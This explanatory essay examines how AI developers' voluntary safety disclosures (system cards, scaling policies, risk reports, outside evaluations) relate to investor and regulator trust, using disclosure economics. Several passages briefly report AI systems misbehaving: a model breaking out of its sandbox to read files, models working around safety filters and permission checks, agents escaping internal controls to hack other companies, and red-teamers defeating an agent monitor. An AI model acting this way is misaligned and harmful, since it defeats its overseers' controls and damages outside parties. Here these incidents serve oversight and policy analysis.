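# Voluntary safety disclosure by AI developers and its effect on trust from investors and regulators

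## What AI developers publish about safety, and who relies on it

Voluntary safety disclosure means publishing information about the risks of one's AI models without a legal duty to do so. It is most common among frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They publish test results, policies on dangerous capabilities and accounts of things that went wrong. Customers, researchers and legislators use this material. Investors and regulators matter more than most readers, because investors decide what a developer pays for capital and regulators decide how closely to watch it. It is an open question whether disclosure makes either group trust a developer more, and whether it should.

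### Documents that developers write themselves

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the faults it knows of and the safeguards it added. It grew out of the model card, a short standard sheet on a model's uses, performance and training data that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reserves the name "system card" for documents about whole products built from several models, but developers now use the two names loosely. The agency also found no common standard for what developers disclose. Meta broke down the training data of its LLaMA model by source, then named no sources for LLaMA 2, and OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. The agency warned that such uneven documents make it hard for readers to compare models or to tell whether a developer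 is withholding information or doesn't have it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a current example. The two products are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas:

| Area | Pages (approx.) | One result that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | The model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon |
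| Cybersecurity | 14 | Strongest overall hacking ability of any model Anthropic had released |
| Safeguards | 18 | Bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Agentic safety (the model acting on its own) | 13 | Inconclusive result on automated influence campaigns |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 49 | Rare cases of working around safety filters or permission checks, under 0.01% of monitored outputs |
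| Model welfare | 27 | Mildly positive view of its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | Better than its predecessors on most tests |

Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house. Outsiders can buy access to Fable 5.1 and repeat a public benchmark, but they have to take the 0.01% figure on trust because it comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use. Outside testers see somewhat more. One found Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it in the card. Before the next version came out in November, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

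A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if, for example, AI progress were twice as fast as before and automation was a plausible cause.

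In the first versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to add specific safeguards if a model reached specific capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its rivals did. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own alongside stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement. The policy also comes with a roadmap of public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress towards these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments.

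Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and anyone can compare their wording. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Outsiders have a harder time knowing whether Anthropic does what the policy requires. The company has committed to commissioning a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that a risk assessment took place without judging its quality.

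Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing its models and practices together. Each report covers all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The first came out in February 2026. The August edition is 186 pages long, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It covers misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For each danger, Anthropic must set out the evidence on what its models can do, the protections in place and the risk that remains, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. In-house specialists draft the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board and the trust normally receive it afterwards.

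In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and revealed an internal "Model 2" that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a more serious problem, that the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

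Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each risk report. It commits to marking every cut and trying to give a brief reason for it, and it shows the full text to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version misleads. Its policy requires outside review only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the cuts would prevent a reader of the public version from judging the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time.

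An incident report is a developer's account of a particular failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got past internal controls and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A company that was broken into can check such a report against its own records, but other readers would need the developer's logs. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic for its logs on August 10. Three weeks later he wrote back that the company had not released them and had not answered most of his questions in full.

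### Reports by outside evaluators

Some organisations examine a developer's models or documents and publish findings under their own name. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story. In October 2026, METR described how one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

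Outside review can change what a developer publishes. METR wrote two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. One covered the text METR first received, and the other accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) told readers to rely on the original review.

METR went further with the August report, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from August 12 to October 29. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had read the public and private versions of the risk report, and it concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, which readers with only that version could not have discovered.

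Readers cannot fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this point in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Readers who doubt Anthropic can now rely on METR instead, which is a real gain if METR is independent, but they still cannot see much of the evidence themselves.

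### Filings that US securities law requires

The natural comparison for voluntary safety disclosures is the filings that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires from companies that sell shares to the American public. A company files an S-1 before it first offers shares. The main part of the S-1, the prospectus, describes the company's business, finances, managers and risk factors, which are things that could harm the company or its share price. Once listed, the company files a 10-K every year with audited accounts and updated risk factors. It also reports certain important events, such as the departure of a chief executive, in an 8-K, usually within four business days.

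The 8-K comes closest to an incident report. CNA explained in September 2026 that SEC rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company must describe what happened and the likely effect on its own finances and operations.

The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is legally "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, in light of the company's whole activity.

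This test can give a very different answer from a test of public safety. Suppose a fault in a model has a probability *p* of causing an accident that would do harm *H* to the public and cost the company *C* in damages, fines and lost customers. Investors care about *p* × *C*, compared with the size of the company, while the public cares about *p* × *H*. *C* can be far smaller than *H*, such as when nobody traces the harm back to the developer, or when the harm exceeds everything the company owns, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. *C* can also be larger than *H*, since a harmless but embarrassing answer from a chatbot might lose its maker a big contract. Fines currently add little to *C*. The maximum under California's new AI law is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in its last private funding round.

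Congress wrote securities law to protect people who buy shares. As CNA pointed out, a developer that sees alarming behavior in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or industry-specific rule.

Filings have stronger enforcement than system cards. Executives sign them, an auditor checks the accounts (though not the risk factors), and investors can sue over false statements. False claims in a system card also carry some legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their products. The two kinds of document also overlap. The day after Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic stated in an update to its S-1 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, complained in *Fable and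 Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had not declared the threshold met in the model's system card.

### From pledges to partial legal duties

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test models before release, report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and share information about dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of this practice into law, so in 2026 voluntary disclosure is often the detail a company adds beyond a legal minimum.

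Anthropic has one framework to comply with the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, and a voluntary one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Many documents combine required and voluntary disclosures. The September system card reports tests that Anthropic ran under both frameworks, so its publication does not by itself show that the company chose to be open. The evidence for that is in specific passages that no rule required.

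### What counts as trust

Trust can't be observed directly, but it affects what investors and regulators do. Investors who trust a developer more can be expected to pay more for its shares and accept a lower return, which reduces its cost of capital. They should also order more shares when it sells them and vote with its managers more often. A regulator that trusts a developer can be expected to inspect it less, apply lighter rules, or accept the company's own evidence instead of running tests itself.

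All of these measures can mislead. The August risk report disclosed that Anthropic's filters had been off for eleven months and that the company had a model apparently stronger than any it sold. Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly, but if they had, a rise in their price might have had nothing to do with confidence in the managers. Light regulation is also an ambiguous sign of trust. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press, and that benefits secretive developers as much as open ones. Showing that disclosure earns trust would require comparing companies that disclose more with companies that disclose less under similar conditions.

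A developer deserves trust if it looks for its own faults, fixes them and describes them truthfully, whether or not anyone rewards it. It could still lose trust by publishing a candid risk report, and a badly run company could gain trust with a polished framework. The filter failure is mixed evidence about whether Anthropic deserves trust, because it shows weak controls but also a willingness to admit them. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of the company after reading the August report, having expected mistakes at least as bad but not that Anthropic would admit all of them. Mowshowitz was presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst mistakes, which a reader cannot verify from the report alone.

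## When disclosure is believed: economic models and laboratory tests

Readers of a developer's risk report have to decide what to infer from what it leaves out. Economists have studied the same problem since around 1980, usually with a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer. They found that buyers can sometimes learn a lot from a seller's silence, but only under certain conditions, which AI developers often fail to meet.

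### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose four companies are worth $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion and $80 billion. Each knows its own value. Investors know the four values but not which company has which, so they consider all four equally likely for any one company. A company can prove its value at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie.

If four companies worth 20, 40, 60 and 80 all stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 50, for each. The company worth 80 would gain 30 by disclosing, so it discloses. Investors then know that a silent company is worth 20, 40 or 60, and they pay 40. That is too little for the company worth 60, so it also discloses, and the price of a silent company falls to 30. The company worth 40 then discloses too. Only the company worth 20 remains, and investors pay 20 for it whether or not it discloses.

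Economists call this process unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the argument in 1981. A silent group breaks up because its best member is worth more than the group's average and gains by disclosing. Milgrom's proof is slightly different. Any company can secure its true value by disclosing, so none will accept less. If investors judge correctly on average, they pay an average of 50 per company, which is also the average true value. Since no company gets less than it is worth, none can get more.

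*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but can't misreport it. He can make vague statements, but they don't help much. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters.

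For this to work, communication must cost nothing and the buyer must be able to tell when something is missing. Milgrom admitted that the second condition was extreme, since the buyer has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." No outside reader of Anthropic's risk reports can verify that the company has reported everything it knows, and Mowshowitz could only presume that it had.

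Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favorable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. If a developer highlights scores of 95, 90 and 85 from twenty comparable safety tests, a careful reader should assume that the other seventeen scores were 85 or lower. An investor who reads only the summary of a 200-page system card is in a similar position, except that AI safety tests rarely share a common scale.

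### Why good companies may also stay silent

Companies often withhold information, and Robert Verrecchia proposed in 1983 that one reason is that disclosure can be costly. Suppose each of the four companies loses 12 by proving its value, perhaps because rivals learn from what it publishes. If investors pay 30 for a silent company, the companies worth 80 and 60 disclose, because they still keep 68 and 48. The companies worth 40 and 20 stay silent, because they would keep only 28 and 8. The price of 30 is correct on average, since a silent company is worth either 20 or 40. Investors undervalue the company worth 40 by 10, which is less than the 12 it would lose by disclosing.

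The same numbers allow another stable outcome. If investors assume that every silent company is worth only 20, the company worth 40 prefers to disclose and keep 28. Companies may therefore disclose more when investors are more suspicious, even if disclosure costs are the same.

When company values vary continuously, a single cut-off can separate companies that disclose from those that stay silent. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and disclosure costs 12. If companies worth less than *x* stay silent, investors pay *x*/2 for a silent company. A company worth exactly *x* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so *x* − 12 = *x*/2, which gives *x* = 24. If the cost doubles to 24, the cut-off doubles to 48. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) explains that Verrecchia showed that the cut-off rises with the cost of disclosure and, in later work, that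 it falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the company more.

Anthropic's defense of its cuts to METR's evidence relied partly on this argument. The argument is reasonable, but a company hiding an embarrassing result could make it too, and outsiders can't measure how much harm a disclosure would have done.

Competition can also keep companies quiet when disclosure is free. The economist V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author studied markets where products differ in several ways and buyers want different things. Better information can make these buyers more willing to switch between sellers. This forces prices down, so even the maker of a good product may prefer to leave buyers uninformed.

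Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold facts whose disclosure wouldn't change the company's future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. One answer is that investors can't be sure the managers have the information. An example with eight companies, in which disclosure is again free, shows how this uncertainty stops unraveling. The managers of four companies have never investigated what their company is worth, and investors expect each of these companies to be worth 50. The managers of the other four know that their companies are worth 20, 40, 60 and 80.

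The companies worth 60 and 80 disclose. If the companies worth 20 and 40 stay silent, investors can't distinguish them from the four that lack the information, so they pay (4 × 50 + 20 + 40) / 6, or about 43.3, for any silent company. Both companies now gain from silence, because disclosing would earn them only 20 and 40. Silence becomes less profitable as fewer companies lack the information. If only one company in ten lacked it, investors would pay about 29 for a silent company, and the company worth 40 would disclose.

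*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example closer to AI testing, in which a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but withholds a bad one, and buyers can't distinguish a withheld result from an inconclusive test. NTIA's warning about uneven AI documents concerned the same confusion. A safety framework can reduce this confusion by committing the developer to specific tests by specific dates, because the developer then can't plausibly claim not to have run the tests.

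In theory, the reason for silence also affects the share price. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager who faces investors with private information. If disclosure is costly and investors know that the manager is informed, the manager discloses more often when the shares are easier to trade, and the shares sell for less than the company's expected cash flows. If investors are unsure whether the manager is informed, disclosure can become rarer as trading gets easier, and the shares can sell at a premium. An investor who sees only a developer's silence doesn't know which case applies.

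### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

If a law required disclosure, companies might respond by learning less about their products. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, in a result they called paradoxical, that a seller will test and disclose when disclosure is voluntary but might fail to do so when it is mandatory.

Suppose testing is free and the product could be worth 20, 40, 60 or 80. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and hidden a bad result. Unraveling lowers the price they will pay a silent seller to 20, so the seller can't lose by testing and publishing. When the law requires sellers to publish any result they have, buyers infer that a silent seller, if honest, hasn't tested, and they pay the average of 50. The seller can then skip testing and still receive 50, which it will prefer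 to an uncertain price between 20 and 80 if it dislikes risk.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extended this to dangerous products and to companies that face different testing costs. Let *h* be the harm that buyers can expect from a product and E(*h*) its average across all products. Let E(*h*|N) be the harm that buyers expect when the company discloses nothing. A company that has tested its product will publish the result only if *h* is below E(*h*|N). Buyers know this, so their estimate must satisfy:

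E(*h*|N) = *q* × E(*h*) + (1 − *q*) × E(*h* | *h* ≥ E(*h*|N))

Here *q* is the probability that a silent company never tested. The first part of the sum covers companies that never tested, and the rest covers companies that are hiding bad results. Because the hidden results are worse than average, buyers expect more harm from a silent company than from the average one.

Polinsky and Shavell found that companies test more when disclosure is voluntary, for two reasons. Testing is less risky because a company can withhold a bad result. Not testing also hurts a company, because people suspect it of hiding something, and only a good test result can remove that suspicion.

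The eight companies from Dye's case show the size of the effect. Suppose none of them knows its value at first, and a test would cost 4 for four of them and 35 for the other four. With voluntary disclosure, the first four test, and a company that discloses nothing sells for 43.3. A test has a one-in-four chance each of revealing a value of 60 or 80, which is 16.7 or 36.7 above that price. The average gain from testing is therefore 13.3, enough to justify paying 4 but not 35. With mandatory disclosure, an untested company sells for 50 and a tested one sells for 50 on average, so no company pays even 4. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing still has some value when disclosure is mandatory, because a company that knows its product's risk can set a better price.

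Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that companies would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more, which produces more good news. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. They noted that mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could also dictate how much companies test, but regulators know too little to do this well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

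A law that required AI developers to publish results on dangerous capabilities but let them decide what to test could therefore backfire. Such a law would also need a regulator that could find out what developers know. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that the state can do this through subpoenas and sworn testimony, which private auditors can't compel.

Developers also choose what kind of test to run. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers control the information, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Suppose a test fails only companies worth 20. Investors would pay 60 for any company that passes, whether it is worth 40, 60 or 80. Similarly, a developer's statement that its model is below a danger threshold doesn't show whether the model is far below it or just under it. Publishing the underlying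 scores would show this.

### Why expense alone proves nothing

Unraveling requires that outsiders be able to check a company's statements. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defended this assumption for ordinary companies by pointing out that managers get private information from reading and drafting budgets. Many other researchers assumed that outsiders disregard a manager's announcement unless some costly action accompanies it.

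Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can infer talent they can't observe directly. Because talented workers find it easier to earn a degree, the extra pay for graduates can make studying worthwhile only for them. When it does, employers can infer talent from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

Suppose a set of checkable safety tests costs a well-managed developer 5 and a badly managed one 25. The badly managed developer pays more because it has to repair more faults before it can pass. Investors reward any developer that passes:

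| Cost if well managed | Cost if badly managed | Reward | Who takes the tests | What investors learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 15 | Well-managed developers only | Which developers are well managed |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | Both | Nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Both | Nothing |

If safety tests cost a well-managed developer 5 and a badly managed one 25, a reward of 15 for taking them would give the first a gain of 10 and the second a loss of 10, so only the well-managed developer would take them. With a reward of 30, the badly managed developer would also gain 5 by taking them. The tests therefore separate the two developers only when the reward lies between their costs. If the tests cost both developers 5, no reward can separate them, because both would gain from any reward above 5 and neither would take the tests for less.

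The middle row assumes that the reward stays at 30 whoever takes the tests, as it might with a government contract open to every developer that passes. Investors, however, would pay less for a pass as more badly managed developers took the tests. Suppose half of all developers are well managed and good management adds 30 to a developer's value. Once one in five badly managed developers takes the tests, the reward falls to 25 and other badly managed developers gain nothing by joining them. Five-sixths of the developers that pass are then well managed, so a pass is still decent evidence of good management, though not proof.

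A long system card mostly takes staff time, which a careless developer can spend as easily as a careful one. Giving outside auditors access to internal logs, however, does more harm to a developer whose logs contain something damaging. Delays are harder to interpret. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks was presumably expensive, but it is evidence of good management only if the same delay would have been more expensive for a worse-run company.

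### One disclosure, two audiences

In these examples everyone agrees about what counts as good news, but investors and regulators often don't. An investor may see the hacking ability of Anthropic's September model as a product that security firms will pay for, while a regulator may see it as a new danger.

Suppose a developer privately learns that its model is much better at finding software flaws than anyone realizes. Disclosing this would add 20 to the developer's value in investors' eyes, but regulators would respond with controls that cost it 30, so it keeps quiet. If the controls cost only 10, it would disclose and come out 10 ahead. Once investors know that a developer may stay silent to avoid controls, they can't be sure that silence means low value, and the pressure that drives unraveling weakens.

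A second audience can also make a claim more believable. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analyzed this in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), where "cheap talk" means statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. A developer speaking privately could tell investors that its model is powerful and regulators that it is harmless, and neither would have much reason to believe it. A public statement reaches both groups, so the developer has to choose between the two claims. Frank Gigler (1994) applied the idea to a company that wants investors to expect strong demand for its product but doesn't want to attract competitors. Investors can partly believe what the company says about demand because exaggerating it would bring in more competition.

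In the same way, regulators could deter AI developers from exaggerating their models' dangerous abilities, since such claims would invite stricter rules. But the effect depends on how regulators respond, and developers risk little by exaggerating while the Trump administration prefers self-policing.

Developers can also address investors and regulators in different documents. Anthropic, for example, declared in its S-1, but not in a system card, that its automated-research threshold had been met. Both documents are public, but a regulator who reads only system cards could miss something that investors know.

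### Costly signals from AI developers

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They asked how governments and companies could show that they mean what they say about AI. They used four types of costly signal that James Fearon and Kai Quek had developed in international relations to explain how states make threats and promises credible.

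A company ties its hands by making a public commitment, such as a safety framework, that would be costly or embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are those the company pays at the outset whatever happens later, such as a large investment in AI testing facilities. Installment costs are spread over time, as when a company agrees to ongoing verification of its systems or to keep accounts of how it uses AI chips. The company also pays reducible costs at the start, but it can recover some of them through its later conduct. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner include here spending on more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand.

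Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two episodes involving AI companies. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers found the card useful, but the three judged that it did little to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the race that followed the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until after others had released similar products. They saw this as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up an early place in the market. They added that few people noticed, because the company had explained the decision in the middle of a long document on its website.

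The comparison caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to Toner that the paper criticized OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. Altman told colleagues that this was dangerous for the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic work. OpenAI's leaders then discussed whether she should leave the board. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left. The paper was one of several sources of conflict, but Altman's objection illustrates a two-audience problem, since a candid comparison might help outsiders judge the company and also help a regulator build a case against it.

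The CSET typology helps identify when a company bears the cost of a signal. It is less useful for judging what the signal proves, because it doesn't cover whether the signal would have cost a careless company more. A rich but reckless developer can afford a testing facility, for example. A public commitment constrains a developer only if breaking it brings a penalty, and Anthropic was free to drop its promise on acceptable risk in February 2026. Investors who relied on that promise now have reason to discount the next one, unless it is enforceable by contract or law.

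### What people do in experiments

Unraveling requires people to distrust silence, and laboratory experiments suggest that many don't distrust it enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show it to another player, the receiver, or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see nothing.

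Senders revealed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond. Their expectations were right on average, so they were sensibly exploiting receivers who guessed too generously. Jin and colleagues also asked receivers what they believed, and many overestimated the numbers that silent senders were hiding. Receivers were this lenient without repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be suspicious if they keep finding out what senders hid.

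Investors in AI developers get much slower feedback than players in a laboratory. Outsiders heard about Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure only when the company told them. Investors may learn nothing from a fault that a developer never discloses.

Leniency from only some investors can change what companies do. In the earlier example of four companies with free disclosure, suppose investors who ignore silence hold three-quarters of the money in the market and pay 50 for a silent company. The other investors reason correctly that a silent company is worth 20 or 40, and pay 30. If the market price is the weighted average, a silent company sells for 45. The company worth 40 therefore gains by staying silent, although it would have disclosed if all investors reasoned correctly.

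*The Dog that Did Not Bark* makes a similar argument about real stock markets. In its model, when share prices don't fully reflect what silence implies, companies are under less pressure to disclose and so disclose less. The study then uses managers' voluntary earnings forecasts to test whether prices respond properly when a forecast is missing. Professional investors may well reason better than laboratory volunteers, but the model shows why it is risky to assume they do just because money is at stake.

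Other experiments tested whether outside checks make company reports more convincing. Kristina Pflugrath, Peter Roebuck and Roger Simnett (2011) showed financial analysts in Australia, the UK and the US a company's social responsibility report. The analysts found it more credible when an outsider had formally checked its contents, a service called assurance. Helen Brown-Liburd and Valentina Zamora (2015) asked investors to judge a company that tied its managers' pay to social performance. When the company reported heavy social investment, the investors valued its shares more highly only if the report came with assurance. The second result is more relevant to AI because it suggests that outside checks matter most when managers have a personal reason to exaggerate. But both studies measured opinions about made-up cases rather than real purchases, and social responsibility reports are easier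 to audit than claims about how an AI model will behave.

Research on AI disclosure has mostly tested statements that a person or company used AI, rather than statements about safety. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects, which began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI in August 2023. They used keywords to identify AI projects before and after the rule took effect, and compared the change in their funding with the change for other projects. The rule reduced the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. Together, these figures suggest that the average contribution per backer also fell by about a fifth.

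Wang and Liang also ran four online experiments to test whether the wording mattered. They took real Kickstarter disclosures, used a language model to produce versions with one feature reversed, and randomly assigned participants to read one version. People were less willing to fund a project when AI did more of the work, because they thought less of the creator's competence. Detailed and authentic-sounding disclosures made them more willing, but very upbeat language had the opposite effect because it raised suspicions of "AI washing", or deceptive claims about AI.

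The 39.8% fall doesn't measure the penalty for honesty about AI safety. Backers of a board game may dislike AI art for reasons that have nothing to do with risk, and they learned from the disclosure who did the work. The findings on wording are a better guide, since a developer's investors also have to decide whether a statement sounds like marketing. But none of these experiments showed investors an AI developer's safety claims, so we can't tell from them how much such claims are worth.

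### Where the models don't fit AI developers

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the seller knows the quality of its product. AI developers often don't know this about their own systems, because tests can be inconclusive and users may find abilities that the developer never tested for. AI developers are therefore closer to Dye's companies, which may be silent because they have no information to disclose, than to the four companies in the unraveling example.

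The models also assume that buyers know what to ask about. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) studied a monopolist some of whose customers are unaware that its product might have a bad effect. The more unaware customers there are, the less likely the company is to disclose. An investor who has never heard of a danger can't treat silence about it as a bad sign, and even a reassuring disclosure would give them a new worry. This problem is especially likely with new AI risks. Before August 2026, few investors would have thought to ask whether Anthropic's filters covered its contractors.

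Harm to outsiders causes a further difficulty. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the buyer is the person who gets hurt, so buyers care about a product's risk. If the company must compensate them for all harm, they stop caring, and it no longer matters whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. The company still takes the risk into account because it pays for the damage and sets its prices accordingly. But someone who dies in an attack planned with an AI model may be neither a customer nor a shareholder, and the damage may exceed anything the developer could pay. The model relies on buyers' caution or the company's liability to make the company account for risk, and in such a case neither would do so fully. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* also finds that the choice between requiring disclosure and relying on lawsuits depends on whether a company faces substantial liability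 for a consumer's harm, and that even a small fraction of naively optimistic buyers weakens the incentive to disclose voluntarily.

Investors' rewards may also be too small. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' own checks can encourage safer AI, although they don't think markets are enough on their own. They describe an investment's value to a particular investor as:

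RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Risk-adjusted value (RAV) is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain that return is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a developer has an expected return of 100 and an uncertainty of 40, and that credible disclosure would cut the uncertainty to 20. For an investor with a λ of 0.5, disclosure raises the developer's risk-adjusted value from 80 to 90. Tomei and colleagues note that λ is low during periods of AI hype. With a λ of 0.1, the value rises only from 96 to 98. That gain of 2 wouldn't cover even the well-managed developer's testing cost of 5 in the earlier example, so no developer would take the tests. The expected return also leaves out harm to other people unless the investor deliberately includes it.

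In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asked how much safety the market would pay for if investors' beliefs weren't the problem. Tsoy models one AI provider and several competing companies that build its AI into their products, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, only the agency suffers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each agency then negotiates a fee for the AI, decides whether to pay for extra safety training, and competes for customers.

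An agency's cost of serving each customer is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and *n* is the effective amount of safety training data. The provider's data counts less toward *n* than the agency's own because it is less relevant to the agency's work. If β is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the accident part of its cost.

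Safer models save the agencies money, so the provider can charge them higher fees. But the provider has to bargain over those savings and usually keeps only part of them, which can lead it to invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of text. Minimum safety standards don't reduce investment in the model and can increase it, though very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

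Tsoy assumed that the agencies know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate. If they didn't, extra spending on safety wouldn't raise the negotiated fee unless the provider could prove that spending. Checkable disclosure would then help make safety profitable. However, the model covers only everyday failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of developers' safety frameworks and risk reports.

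## How much AI developers disclose, and how far outsiders can check it

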